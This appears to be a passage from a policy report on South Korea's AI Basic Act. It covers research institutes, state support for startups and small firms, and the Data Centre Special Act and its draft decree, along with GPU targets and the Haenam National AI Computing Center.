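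The Council found that nearly every ministry was running its own AI courses for universities, with overlapping content and different conditions for each grant. It gave itself until the end of June 2026 to work out how to combine them. Article 21 makes one minister responsible for training specialists but gives him no control over other ministries' programmes, so the Council has to coordinate them.

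### Articles 22-2 and 22-3

The December 2025 amendment added two articles on research institutes. In the official English list under the Ministry of Science and ICT, Article 22-2 is titled "Establishment and support of AI research institutes". Article 22-3 covers establishing and operating research institutions "for securing AI technology".

According to Digital Today, the amendment provides a legal basis for setting up and running an AI institute. Digital Today does not list the institute among the provisions that had to wait six months for a revised decree, so this part of the amendment took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The ministry can now cite the Act when it requests funding for an institute, which the original version did not clearly allow outside AI safety.

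The government has planned two institutes, one of which, the National Science AI Institute, is to run the K-Moonshot platform. In January 2026 the council that oversees state-funded science institutes told Bae that the institute would open in June, according to Digital Today's *MSIT wraps up agency briefings, steps up public communication with live disclosure*. The master plan, dated a month later, still gave the end of March as the deadline.

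### The national superintelligence institute

Under the master plan, the science ministry is to found a second, more ambitious institute, provisionally named the "national superintelligence institute", to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and other technology that could change which countries lead in AI. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond them. The plan uses both terms without clearly distinguishing them.

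The Council believes the race to build larger models is becoming a race to AGI, and cites American programmes that give researchers shared computing power and data. It says Korean AGI research is small and divided among state institutes, companies and universities. It therefore wants the institute to be a specialised, independent national body that can pursue the work for many years, with the aim of putting Korea in the top three for AI technology by 2030.

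The science ministry was to agree on a plan with the budget ministry by the end of June 2026 and open the institute by the end of December. The plan had to cover support for top researchers, funding, guarantees of independence and any new or amended laws.

Article 22-3 looks well suited to a state institute for advanced AI, and it was already in force when the Council issued the master plan in February, yet the Council still expected legislation. This may be because the Council had a draft of the plan in November 2025, before the Assembly passed the amendment. Another possible reason is that an institute competing for the world's best researchers may need exemptions from the pay and management rules for public bodies, which a general article on research institutes may not provide. The safest reading is that the Act lets the government found the institute, but the terms on which it can hire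 and spend may depend on another law. Its budget depends on a separate decision.

The institute seems to be behind schedule. 정's detailed July report on the ministry's plans, published two weeks after the first deadline, covers supercomputers, quantum computing, nuclear reactors and K-Moonshot, but not a superintelligence institute. The subject is still on the ministry's agenda. In August, the ministry held a meeting on preparing for the AGI era that emphasized securing top-tier AI models, according to Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* (2026). But by early December, there was no public sign that the ministry had settled the founding plan or opened the institute, and it had less than four weeks left to meet the final deadline.

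## State support for startups, small firms and AI adoption

Articles 16 to 20, 22 and 26 of the AI Basic Act cover the stages after research, when companies sell AI and other companies and public bodies start to use it. The December 2025 amendment added Article 17-2 and extended Articles 16 and 18. The table draws on ITIF's summary of the original Act and Digital Today's report on the amendment.

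| Article | The state must | The state may |
|---|---|---|
| 16. Adoption | Consider AI products first when it buys goods and services | Help companies and public bodies with AI products, advice, training and costs |
| 17. Small and medium firms | Give them priority in AI support | – |
| 17-2. Users' costs | – | Pay some or all of the cost for people who have difficulty using AI |
| 18. Startups | – | Support founders with training, commercialisation and finance, including through investment funds |
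| 19. AI in other industries | Make policies that encourage it | Favour such projects in state research funding |
| 20. Reform of rules | Improve the laws and systems that affect the AI industry | Support studies and public consultation |
| 22. Expansion abroad | Follow world trends and promote cooperation | Help companies with joint research, standards, marketing and foreign investment |
| 26. Industry association | – | Subsidise its work |

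None of these articles entitles a particular company to money. The duties in Articles 16 and 17 concern whom officials consider first, and they matter only once a public body has decided to buy something or a ministry to run a support programme.

### Selling to the state

Article 16 allows the national and local governments to help others adopt AI by developing and distributing AI products, advising and training firms (especially small ones), and contributing to the cost. Since 21 July 2026, it has also required state bodies to give AI products "priority consideration" when they buy products or order services for their work. The science ministry wanted the public sector to act as a catalyst for the industry, according to Asia Business Daily.

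An official can meet this duty and still buy a product without AI. The preference also does not favor one AI company over another. It matters mainly where AI competes with an older method, for example when an agency chooses between buying software that reads paper forms and paying a contractor to type them in.

Officials have reason to be wary of buying new technology, because they may have to repay their institution if a purchase goes wrong. According to Digital Today, the amendment removes that risk unless the official acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Asia Business Daily reports more briefly that the institutions themselves are exempt from liability, which would be a far bigger concession. Digital Today's version is more detailed and fits the purpose better, because it protects officials from claims by their own institution. It leaves open whether members of the public harmed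 by a product can claim against the institution.

The enforcement decree determines which products qualify. According to Shin & Kim, the May 2026 draft allows two routes: the science ministry can list a product in a notice, or the Korea AI Promotion Association can confirm that the product uses AI. Article 26 provides for this nonprofit association, whose other tasks include surveys and statistics, shared facilities, public education and help for companies going abroad. Shin & Kim identify it as the Korea AI and Software Industry Association and expect its confirmation to become a key requirement in public purchasing.

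An industry association would therefore control access to an advantage in public tenders. Because it represents the companies that ask for confirmation, it has little reason to refuse them. The draft's test is also easy to pass, since the association confirms only that a product contains AI technology, not that it works well. Unless the association or the ministry adds a stricter test, a supplier might qualify by attaching a minor AI feature to ordinary software.

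The government approved the final version of the revised enforcement decree on 14 July 2026, a week before the delayed parts of the amendment took effect. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists the same main subjects as the draft: public purchasing, help with users' costs, venture funding for startups, and research institutes.

A second purchasing preference dates from the original Act. Shin & Kim explain that under Article 35, when the government chooses products that use high-impact AI, it must give priority to those whose makers have assessed the effect on people's basic rights. Unlike the newer preference, this one distinguishes between AI companies.

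### Small firms, startups and users' costs

Article 17 requires the government to give small and medium firms "priority consideration" when it carries out AI support policies. The duty covers every ministry's AI support, but it is weak. It has no effect in programmes open only to small firms, because all the applicants have the same priority. It can make a difference where small and large firms compete for the same money, but the wording lets officials decide how much weight to give size relative to quality.

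Article 18 of the AI Basic Act allows the state to support startup founders through training, commercialisation and finance, and through the institutions that help them. The state hardly needed a new power for most of this, because a separate law, the *Support for Small and Medium Enterprise Establishment Act* (in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version), already has articles on national plans for startups and on projects to help them.

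The amendment made Article 18 more useful by linking AI policy to the state's "fund of funds", which invests in private venture funds rather than directly in companies. Any central ministry can now seek to use the fund for AI startups after consulting the Minister of SMEs and Startups. Under the May draft, the ministry's head asks Korea Venture Investment, the agency that manages the fund, to draw up an AI investment plan that reflects the consultation. The science ministry can start this process but can't direct the money alone, and private fund managers normally pick the companies.

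The amendment also allows a public fund for AI startups, in which ordinary people can invest alongside the national and local governments. As with the fund of funds, the amendment authorizes the fund but does not provide money for it.

On 20 February 2025, 11 months before the Act took effect, the SME ministry submitted *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025), its plan for spreading the use of AI through startups, to the committee that later became the Council. The ministry thought startups lacked customers, investment and opportunities abroad. It set a target of five AI unicorns (private startups worth at least $1 billion) by 2027, when by its count South Korea had none. It also aimed to raise the country from 12th to fifth in a global assessment of AI use by small firms. The 2025 amendment addresses the lack of customers and investment.

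Article 17-2 supports demand by letting the state cover individuals' AI costs. Digital Today and Asia Business Daily present this as help for people on low incomes or in financial difficulty. The May draft is much broader, covering the groups that the state must involve in AI policy, including people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, welfare recipients and employees of small firms outside the capital region. It also covers talent at universities outside the capital region and people in science and engineering.

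These groups could include a well-paid engineer but might exclude a poorly paid shop worker in Seoul. The list makes more sense as industrial policy than as a welfare measure, because engineers and small firms' employees are likely to use paid AI tools at work. Being on the list doesn't bring a payment, and a government that sets up a scheme can limit it to the poorest applicants if funds are short.

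### Other industries, old rules and foreign markets

Article 19 requires the government to have policies that encourage "AI convergence", the Korean policy term for the use of AI in other industries. The government may also favour such projects when allocating research funds.

The industry ministry is responsible for much of this work. 김돈정's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026), a Korea University professor's overview of support programmes, describes how the ministry is reorganising its industrial research around manufacturing AI. The ministry aims to add at least 500 "AI factories" and to raise productivity by 30% or more where companies bring AI into production. Article 19 covers all this, but it is unlikely to have prompted the research plan, which the ministry set out in January 2026, the month the Act took effect.

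Article 20 requires the government to improve the laws and systems that affect the AI industry, and allows it to support research and consultation to prepare the reforms. The duty to improve them has no obvious point of completion.

In September 2025 the SME ministry was preparing a bill on the use and spread of AI among small and medium firms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training*. The bill was to include a text and data mining exemption that would let companies train AI on copyrighted works without liability for infringement. Small firms find it especially hard to secure such data. Five months later, in the master plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회 (the Council) preferred licensing. Article 20 obliges the government to work on the problem but does not specify which approach to take.

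Article 22 requires the government to follow global trends and promote cooperation, and allows it to help companies expand abroad. This help can include information, joint research, work on international standards, marketing and finding foreign investors. The government can hand the task to a public or private organisation and subsidise it. The SME ministry's scheme for AI startups seeking American investment works this way. Smilegate Investment, a Korean investment company, runs it with overseas investors. The ministry planned to take about 20 startups, none more than ten years old.

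### What startups could get in 2026

The 2026 budget contains 9.9 trillion won (about $6.6 billion) for AI, spread over 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies. The SME ministry has 0.9 trillion won of it, or 9%. Small firms can also apply to other ministries, so their share of the total could well be larger. 김돈정 lists these programmes among others:

| Programme | Run by | Support |
|---|---|---|
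| AX Sprint | 11 ministries | 754 billion won for 229 AI products |
| Deep-tech and AI startup fund | SME ministry | 0.3 trillion won for investment |
| Research vouchers for small and mid-sized firms | Science ministry | 22 awards of 800 million won, over two years |
| Research that AI companies design themselves | Science ministry | 14 awards of 650 million won, over two years |
| Regional AI transformation | SME ministry with Gangwon and South Chungcheong provinces | 7 billion won a year for two years; the provinces add at least 40% of the total cost |
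| AI agents for small manufacturers | SME ministry | 24 six-month trials, then 16 two-year projects |

AX Sprint ("AX" is Korean shorthand for the switch to AI) is the largest of these and the best evidence of take-up. Ministries identify needs in their own fields, and the budget ministry coordinates. Companies get help with developing models, testing, preparing for mass production and finding buyers. The products are supposed to reach the market within one or two years. On 19 June 2026 the ministries announced the 229 winners, whose average share is about 3.3 billion won ($2.2 million).

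The number of winners is stronger evidence that companies want the money than that the support works. The first products are not due until about mid-2027, and until then nobody can tell how many will find customers who pay the full price. The 2026 budget provides only 0.6 trillion won for AX Sprint, so the larger total probably includes later payments, which would depend on the next budget.

중소벤처기업부's *2026년도 중소기업기술혁신개발사업(도메인특화AI모델개발) 시행계획 공고* (2026), one of two calls from the SME ministry that spring, invited small firms to develop AI models for specialised tasks that many businesses share. Applications were open from 9 April to 7 May, and the ministry planned to sign agreements in July. The call came under an existing research programme for small firms, so the ministry didn't need the AI Basic Act to issue it.

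The other, 중소벤처기업부's *2026년도 창업패키지(AI 인재 실증형) 창업기업 모집공고* (2026), was for startups up to seven years old in five "deep-tech" fields. The ministry matches each startup with graduates of the government's AI courses, whom the startup hires to work on a problem it wants AI to solve. This links AI training to a first job. The ministry also provides money for commercialisation.

The Act's direct influence is easier to see in the advice companies get. Both ministries held briefings for small firms and startups after the Act took effect, and on 24 March 2026 they announced more, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Continue AI Policy Briefings*. Officials explained both the available support and the new rules, and collected complaints to use while fines were on hold.

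### An invented startup in Wonju

A hypothetical four-year-old company in Wonju, Gangwon Province, has 20 employees and makes software that marks possible tumours on CT scans. It wants to sell the software to hospitals in Korea and the United States. The company will have duties under the AI Basic Act because medical devices are among the high-impact areas in CSET's translation. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, meeting similar duties under the Digital Medical Products Act can count towards those under the AI Basic Act.

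Under Article 16, the company can ask the industry association to confirm that its software uses AI. If the association does, public hospitals covered by the purchasing rule must consider that software first when buying, though they can still choose a rival's software or none. Private hospitals have no such duty. If the company assesses its product's effect on patients' rights, it can also seek the Article 35 preference, which could put it ahead of a rival that skipped the assessment.

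The company can apply for money under Article 16, but it isn't guaranteed any. AX Sprint would suit software that is nearly ready for sale, but the 2026 winners have already been chosen, and a new round would need a new budget. Asia Business Daily reported that the decree also gives public research institutes and national universities administrative and financial grounds to open their laboratories to companies. That could help the company test its software, if an institute or university agrees to let it in.

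Under Article 17, the company can insist that officials give it priority in AI support because it is a small firm, but it can't insist on receiving that support. This priority is the closest thing it has to a legal claim. Article 17-2 provides nothing for the company itself, but its employees belong to one of the groups in the draft decree because they work for a small firm outside the capital region. If the national or provincial government set up a scheme, the employees could apply for help with the cost of, for example, an AI programming assistant.

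**Article 18.** A four-year-old company is young enough for the package that matches startups with AI trainees, if its work falls within one of the five eligible fields. It could also seek investment from a private fund that has received money from the fund of funds. It would have to persuade the fund's managers that it will make a profit, and the Act does not require them to invest.

Under Article 19, a ministry may favour a medical imaging company's research proposal, because medical imaging is a clear case of AI used in another industry. The company could also apply for one of the science ministry's vouchers, but there are only 22 for the whole country. Gangwon's regional programme is probably a better option. Six bodies, including an agency in Wonju, run the programme, which has funding for two years. They plan to build a shared GPU centre for health and biotechnology companies and to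 help at least 80 firms develop and test AI.

**Articles 20, 22 and 26.** The company can ask for a rule change, for instance on the use of hospital records, and take part in any consultation the government holds, but it has no right to the change. It can also apply for one of about 20 places in the American investment scheme, and seek shared facilities or help abroad from the industry association, if the association offers them.

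The company is legally entitled to priority for one form of support and first consideration for another. It must apply for any funding that would cover salaries, and most of that funding also depends on the yearly budget. Its location could matter more than Articles 16 to 20, because the same firm in Seoul would have no access to Gangwon's programme.

### Should small firms come first?

ITIF accepts that small firms deserve help, citing a 2023 OECD review which found that they create many of South Korea's jobs and spread digital technology through the economy. But it objects to giving them priority in law. It argues that large firms make most of the investment in AI and have the money for costly research and the sales networks to compete abroad. A startup may invent something valuable but never reach the world market without a large partner. ITIF therefore says that putting small firms first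 could "stifle South Korea's long-term ability to build globally competitive AI champions".

ITIF wants the Assembly to delete the priority for small firms from Article 17. It also asks the science ministry to carry out Articles 18 and 19 in a "size-neutral" way, so that large firms get resources for expanding AI in key industries while small ones keep their training and commercialisation help. The request is easy to meet for Article 19, because nothing in ITIF's own summary of that article favours small firms. It is harder to meet for Article 18, which exists to help people start companies, because it's difficult to see what size-neutral support for startups would look like.

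One defense of favoring small firms in other areas is that it only restores some balance, since large firms already get most of the state's support for computing and AI models.

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for its Korean model project, four led by large companies or their subsidiaries (Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI) and one by a startup, Upstage. The industry ministry also tends to fund research in sectors where big exporters dominate. It plans to spend 450 billion won on fully autonomous ships between 2026 and 2032, and 689 billion won on AI chips that run inside products, mainly for the country's established industries. Smaller suppliers can take part in such projects, but the customer will usually be a shipbuilder or carmaker.

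The evidence that large firms get most of the computing is much less clear. The science ministry has 2.1 trillion won in 2026 to expand access to computing power, more than twice the SME ministry's whole AI budget, but that figure doesn't show who uses the chips. Article 25 of the Act points against the claim, since it directs the government to support the use of data centres by small firms and research institutions in particular. Supporting the claim would require figures on how the ministry allocates GPU time.

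AX Sprint gives some support to ITIF's worry about spreading money thinly. An average award of 3.3 billion won can help a company finish a product, but it won't pay for training a frontier model, and 229 such awards don't add up to one global competitor. However, those products don't need their own frontier models, and the government funds large models through a different programme. Article 17 hasn't forced it to take money from one programme for the other. ITIF wrote before the Act took effect and cited no case of a large firm losing support because of the priority rule. Such a case, in a programme open to firms of every size, would be much better evidence for deleting the rule.

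## Clusters, test sites and data centres

Articles 23, 24 and 25 of the AI Basic Act cover districts where AI companies can locate near each other, facilities where they can test products, and the data centres that run their models. Articles 23 and 24 give the state powers, while Article 25 requires it to promote data centres. Article 25 left the hardest problems of building data centres to other laws, and in May 2026 the Assembly passed a second statute to deal with them.

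### Clusters and test sites

Article 23 lets the national and local governments bring AI companies and institutions together in one area, designate it as an AI cluster and support it with money, technical help and administrative assistance. Designation does not come with a fixed amount of funding. Other laws also still apply, so a company in a cluster needs the same building permit and electricity grid connection as a company outside it.

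The science ministry is already building regional centres for applying AI to local industry. According to 정, it began four in 2026: the southwest (vehicles and energy), the southeast (precision manufacturing), Daegu and North Gyeongsang (health care and robots) and North Jeolla (AI factories). The central region, Gangwon and Jeju are to follow in 2027. Article 23 would cover all seven, but the ministry can fund them from its budget without designating them.

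Officials also use "cluster" for things that have little to do with Article 23. The government plans to designate data centre clusters in early 2027, and the newer data centre law has "special zones" with their own benefits.

Article 24 allows the state to build and run "AI demonstration infrastructure", meaning equipment and sites for trials and performance tests (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The state can also open existing public facilities to companies, so the enforcement decree covers the laboratories of research institutes and national universities.

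Chip designers may gain the most from this. Customers hesitate to buy an AI chip that has never run in a working data centre, and no data centre wants to be the first to try it. In the master plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회 (the Council) asked the science ministry for an objective way of evaluating Korean AI chips. It also asked for a support centre, by the end of 2026, where security companies can test their products. Both requests fit within Article 24 but could be met without it.

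### What Article 25 left to other laws

Article 25 requires the government to pursue policies that encourage companies to build and run AI data centres. These include administrative and financial support, help for small firms and research bodies that want to use the centres, and support for AI infrastructure outside the capital region.

The master plan lists the obstacles data centres still faced in February 2026: uncertain supplies of power and land, long construction times, permits, and opposition from residents. Article 25 does little about any of them, because the rules that matter are in other statutes. A large data centre needs a building permit under the Building Act, a consultation on its energy use under the Energy Use Rationalization Act, and a grid impact assessment under a special act on distributed energy. The assessment is an advance study of how a big new consumer will affect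 the power network. Article 25's general duty to promote data centres does not change the tests in those laws or require a mayor to issue a permit.

Power supply is the worst of these problems. Financial News' *Korea Aims for Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a grid close to saturation, with so few transmission lines and substations that developers have little choice of site. Funding under Article 25 could help pay for a grid connection, but only where the grid has spare capacity.

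The government never relied on Article 25 alone. In August 2025, almost five months before the AI Basic Act took effect, Bae told cloud companies that he planned a special law to speed up data-centre construction, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes special law to support AI data-center construction* (2025). The first bill from Assembly members came earlier, in May 2025, and 경기도의회 (2026), the Gyeonggi provincial council, records another dated 8 January 2026, two weeks before the Act took effect.

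### The Data Centre Special Act

The Assembly passed the Special Act on the Promotion of the AI Data Center Industry (the Data Centre Special Act) on 7 May 2026. The act merged six bills, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition. One of the opposition sponsors was Lee Hae-min, now the presidential AI secretary. The government promulgated the act on 9 June, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027, later than the February date in early reports.

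The new law depends on the AI Basic Act for its central definition. Shin & Kim explain that an "AI data centre" is a facility under Article 25(1) of the AI Basic Act that also meets standards of equipment and size in a presidential decree. Almost everything a developer can actually use comes from the newer statute:

- **A single window (Article 18).** A developer can send one application to the science ministry for all the permits it needs, instead of applying to each authority.
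- **Automatic approval (also Article 18).** If an authority does not refuse its part of a combined application within the legal period, the permit counts as granted the next day. The period is 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for the energy consultation.
- **The grid exemption (Article 19).** Data centres outside the capital region can skip the grid impact assessment, up to a size that the decree sets.

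The law also provides for direct purchases of renewable electricity, lighter building standards, and public help with roads, water and power lines. It allows for special zones outside the capital region, where companies can avoid certain charges, such as those for converting farmland and forest, and get priority for state credit guarantees.

When the AIDC Special Act passed, Bae called it "a core foundation" for building the country's AI infrastructure faster, according to Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026). He had described the AI Basic Act's draft decree in much the same terms six months earlier. For data centres, the description fits the Special Act far better because that law changes what other authorities have to do.

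### The draft decree

The science ministry published the draft decree and rules on 20 November 2026. Comments are open until 30 December, with a public hearing on 9 December, and the ministry wants the final text to take effect on the same day as the law. Any of the numbers below could still change.

*비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) sets out which data centres qualify. A centre must have AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) and the power and cooling to run them. Its AI equipment must either draw at least 250 kW and account for half of the centre's computing power demand, or draw at least 5 MW regardless of share. The whole facility must be designed to use no more than 1.5 times the power of its computing equipment, which limits the power used for cooling and other overheads. The ministry expects a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.4 in operation.

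The 5 MW route is for older data centres converting to AI in stages. The ministry first considered 10 MW. Centres that rent space to other companies' servers also qualify.

*모듈형·NPU도 고려해야"…정부, AIDC 특별법 세부기준 다듬는다* (한, 2026) reports that industry had asked at a September forum for clear rules on Korean-made AI chips, modular centres that grow unit by unit, and speculative applicants who reserve power they may never use. The draft counts the Korean chips as accelerators. It also requires each developer to name a construction date within a year of notifying the ministry, which should deter some speculators. It has no separate rules for modular centres, so a company that adds a unit every few months can't yet be sure how often it will have to notify the ministry or seek a new permit.

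The grid exemption applies up to 50 MW of contracted power, the maximum that a customer can draw under its electricity contract.

### One application under both procedures

A 45 MW data centre in Gunsan, on the west coast and well outside the capital region, would qualify if at least 30 MW (45 divided by 1.5) went to computing equipment, including at least 5 MW for AI.

| Step | Until 9 March 2027 | From 10 March 2027, under the draft decree |
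|---|---|---|
| Applying | A separate application to each authority | One application to the science ministry, or separate ones |
| Before the permit reviews | No joint stage | 7 days for the ministry to circulate the papers, 10 for the authorities to check them, 30 for the ministry's review, then a decision by the Council |
| Grid impact assessment | 150 days | None, because the centre is under 50 MW |
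| Energy consultation | 90 days | 90 days, then automatic approval |
| Building permit | Ordinary standards for parking and public art | 20% less parking; server rooms do not count towards the art requirement |
| If an authority is late | The company waits | The permit counts as granted, if the company used the combined application |

Under the old procedure, the two energy reviews take 150 days if they run at the same time and everyone is on time. The combined application takes up to 47 days to reach the Council, and the energy consultation takes another 90. That makes 137 days plus however long the Council needs, so by these time limits the company saves about two weeks at best.

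The company would save more by ignoring the single window. The grid exemption does not depend on a combined application, so it could apply separately and face only the 90-day consultation and the city's building permit. It would give up automatic approval, which is useful if it expects an authority to stall.

An 80 MW centre would lose the exemption completely, since the draft has no sliding scale. A combined application would take up to 47 days, plus the Council's time, plus another 150 days, which is slower than the old procedure when that procedure works. But the developer would know the latest date for an answer, which matters a great deal to lenders, and would have less to prepare. The ministry and the climate ministry also plan to put combined applications and the largest projects first in the queue for grid assessments. Centres of any size in special zones would skip the non-technical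 part of the assessment, because developers complained that it took so long to prepare.

The published outline sets no deadline for the Council's step, and the full Council did not meet between February and November 2026. If each combined application must wait for a full meeting, the safeguard could take longer than the permit reviews. The Council could avoid this by meeting more often or letting a smaller group decide.

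"Automatic approval" is also weaker than its name suggests. Song Do-young, a lawyer in the group that worked on the decree, told the September forum that the system does not guarantee approval, 한 reported. It requires authorities to answer on time, but they can still refuse. An overworked official with a week left may well do so, and the developer would then have to start again.

A data centre can have its permits and a finished building and still have to wait for power, because new transmission lines and substations have their own procedures and construction periods. People in the industry made this point in November, according to 한.

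### The dispute over gas

Most large customers get their electricity through the national power market. A direct purchase agreement instead lets a customer buy from a particular generator at a fixed price for years. An earlier version of the Data Centre Special Act would have let data centres outside the capital region sign such agreements with plants burning liquefied natural gas (LNG) as well as renewable generators.

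Ministries disagreed about direct purchase in general, and in April 2026 Financial News reported that the bill had stalled as a result. The industry ministry wanted to allow it broadly, because foreign technology companies get long-term cheap power this way and might not invest in South Korea without it. The finance ministry feared distortions in the power market and lower tax revenue, and asked why one industry should have special terms.

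The gas clause drew the most opposition. Critics argued that a law encouraging fossil fuel would contradict the country's emissions targets and slow the move to renewables. The Assembly's judiciary committee removed the clause. Shin & Kim attribute the removal to concern that tying gas plants to particular customers could make the national grid harder to run. Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly... Introduction of Approval Timeout System (Comprehensive)* attributes it to talks with the climate ministry. That ministry handles both energy and the environment, so both objections probably influenced the decision.

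The renewable option survived, but data centres run around the clock, so a company that buys solar power directly will still need the grid, or a lot of storage, when solar farms aren't generating. Developers wanted the clause because a nearby gas plant could have supplied power continuously. One industry official told Asia Business Daily after the vote that power needed "a wider range of policy alternatives".

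### "Only promotion and zero regulation"

Kim Byung-kwon, director of the Green Transition Institute, a Korean environmental group, made the broadest criticism at a forum on 30 April 2026. He said the law "only has promotion and zero regulation", according to a machine translation of Bizhankook's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly*. He wanted compulsory renewable energy and public reporting of each centre's power use. Germany, by contrast, requires new and large data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2027, according to Bizhankook.

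Other speakers had narrower objections. Lee Sun-mi of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, said automatic approval would push officials to process files without proper review. The forum's main example was the fire risk from the large high-voltage batteries in data centres. The fire authority's consent is part of the building permit, so it could be granted automatically if the safety review ran late.

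Kim Chul-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute questioned the grid exemption. He said South Korea has enough electricity in total but too few lines to carry it to the capital region. He did not think this justified excusing developers elsewhere from planning their own generation. He added that if a data centre used the public grid cheaply and then failed, everyone else would bear the cost.

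Residents have the weakest position in the law. Under Article 16, the government "may" collect their opinions but does not have to. The ministry plans to issue a guideline for these consultations in the first half of 2027, so developers could file applications before it exists.

"Zero regulation" is an exaggeration. Shin & Kim point out in *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026) that operators must still meet older duties on data security and disaster management. Large centres still face the technical part of the grid assessment. The 1.5 limit on overheads is a real efficiency standard, although a developer that misses it can still build and loses only the law's benefits. But Kim Byung-kwon is right that the law offers renewable energy as an option and does not require it.

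The 50 MW limit is the part most likely to cause problems later. The plan in September was to count a centre's total contracted power after any expansion, which would stop one operator from adding exempt halls one by one. But five companies could still each build a 45 MW centre near the same substation, drawing 225 MW in total, without any of them needing an assessment.

The government has responded mostly with procedural measures. During the bill's passage, the judiciary committee added the Council's review of combined applications as a check on automatic approval. At the September forum, Kim Kyung-man, who heads the science ministry's AI policy office, acknowledged complaints and conflicts with residents and promised to collect opinions openly. Bae promised to work with the climate ministry on stable power. The two ministries' policies also differ by region. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens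 power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* describes stricter grid assessments around Seoul alongside the exemptions elsewhere. None of these steps addresses the demand for compulsory renewables.

Some members of the ruling party want changes before the law takes effect. *정부는 AIDC 규제 완화 추진하는데…국회선 인허가 강화 움직임* (한, 2026) describes two bills. Chae Hyun-il's would require a separate permit from the mayor or governor for large centres, after the developer had published its plans and residents had commented. Han Jeong-ae's would exclude certain building permits from automatic approval to protect homes and schools, and would favour centres that use power generated nearby. Han's bill addresses the critics' strongest point while adding little delay. Chae's would add a new permit to a law meant to reduce the number of procedures, and nobody has yet explained how it would fit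 with the single window.

### The National AI Computing Center

The largest public project is the National AI Computing Center at Solaseado, a planned town in Haenam county in the far southwest. Construction started on 3 August 2026. The Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), a public-private company, owns the center and will build and run it.

*과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026) reports that three parties set up KOACC in June 2026: the government, the National Growth Fund (a state investment fund under the Financial Services Commission) and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's computer services company. The consortium includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT, Samsung Electronics and the regional government. The state therefore shares ownership with some of the companies most likely to use the centre or sell to it. Small firms and universities will have to rely on the promise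 of reasonable prices.

iNews24's *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 2.4065 trillion won (about $1.6 billion) |
| Power | 40 MW at first, then 80 MW |
| GPUs | 15,000 by 2028, 50,000 by 2030 |
| First service | 2027, from an existing Samsung SDS data centre |
| Completion | 2028 |

The centre will include a research area of the kind Article 24 describes, where Korean chip designers can test prototypes and then run proven chips in commercial service.

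Haenam county cleared its permits within a month, according to iNews24. It used the old procedure, seven months before the single window opens. The site had renewable power, water and grid capacity, and the county badly wanted the project. This is only one case, and the project is a national flagship, but it suggests that a willing local government and a well-supplied site matter more than the form of the application. The Special Act should make more difference where an authority is slow or reluctant.

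The ministry chose the Samsung SDS consortium for the centre in October 2025, three months before the AI Basic Act took effect, so the Act did not create the centre. Article 25 now covers the state's support for it, while the money comes from public investment and the companies.

### Fifty thousand GPUs

The master plan brings forward the government's existing target of at least 50,000 advanced GPUs from 2030 to the end of 2028 and assigns it to the science ministry. The Council considered that number too small for a top-three country.

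The computing centre alone will not meet the ministry's target of 50,000 GPUs in time. It is due to have 15,000 in 2028, 30% of the target, and 50,000 only in 2030. The other 35,000 must come from chips the state already holds and from new purchases installed elsewhere. The ministry had to survey the country's GPUs by the end of June 2026 and has until the end of December to plan how to distribute the state's GPUs, including those it already had. How it divides these GPUs among model developers is part of the Korean model project.

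Ministers sometimes quote a much larger number than the public target. In May 2026 Bae promised 260,000 advanced GPUs by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily, and said the government was discussing private investment that would go beyond that number. The public target is about a fifth of the 260,000, so most of those GPUs would have to belong to companies, and the figure is a poor measure of what a university or a startup will be able to use.

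The yearly budget pays for the public GPUs, and missing the 50,000 target would break no law.

### The 550 trillion won

On 29 June 2026 the government announced a plan for 18.4 GW of AI data centres, one of three "megaprojects" alongside semiconductors and AI for robots and machines. That is 230 times the full size of the National AI Computing Center. Two weeks later, in a report to the president, the science ministry put investment by SK, GS, Naver and other private companies in gigawatt-scale centres at 550 trillion won (about $370 billion).

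If the two totals describe the same projects, they come to about 30 trillion won per gigawatt, almost exactly the same rate as the Haenam centre. The sum is therefore plausible for that much capacity, though this does not show that anyone will build it. As recently as April, Financial News reported a government goal of about 100 trillion won in private investment over five years, which also covered power grids and other new industries.

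Construction has begun on a small part of what companies and ministers have announced:

| Project | Last reported stage | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Computing Center, Haenam | Under construction since August 2026 | Public and private investment; Article 25 covers state support |
| Public GPUs | 50,000 due by the end of 2028 | Yearly budget; target in the Article 6 master plan |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services, Ulsan | Under construction since 2025 | Private investment under ordinary permit laws |
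| SK Telecom and OpenAI, southwest | Planned | Private investment; could use the Special Act from March 2027 |
| Other Samsung data centres, Haenam | Planned | The same |
| Gigawatt-scale centres by SK, GS, Naver and others | Announced | The same |

Some of the announcements in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Samsung plans to put 17 trillion won into data centres at Solaseado, but that total includes the 2.4 trillion won national centre, so about 14.6 trillion won is additional and still to come.

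The government supports these projects through bodies that need no statute. A task force of ministries first met on 14 July 2026 and is to meet monthly to discuss land, power, water and finance. An alliance of companies and officials followed on 29 July, co-chaired by Bae and the head of SK Telecom. Shin & Kim list 12 companies in its leadership, including Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Kakao and the chip designer FuriosaAI. The alliance also advises on the legal reforms its members want, and the ministry consulted it, among other groups, on the draft decree. Residents near the proposed sites have no comparable forum yet.

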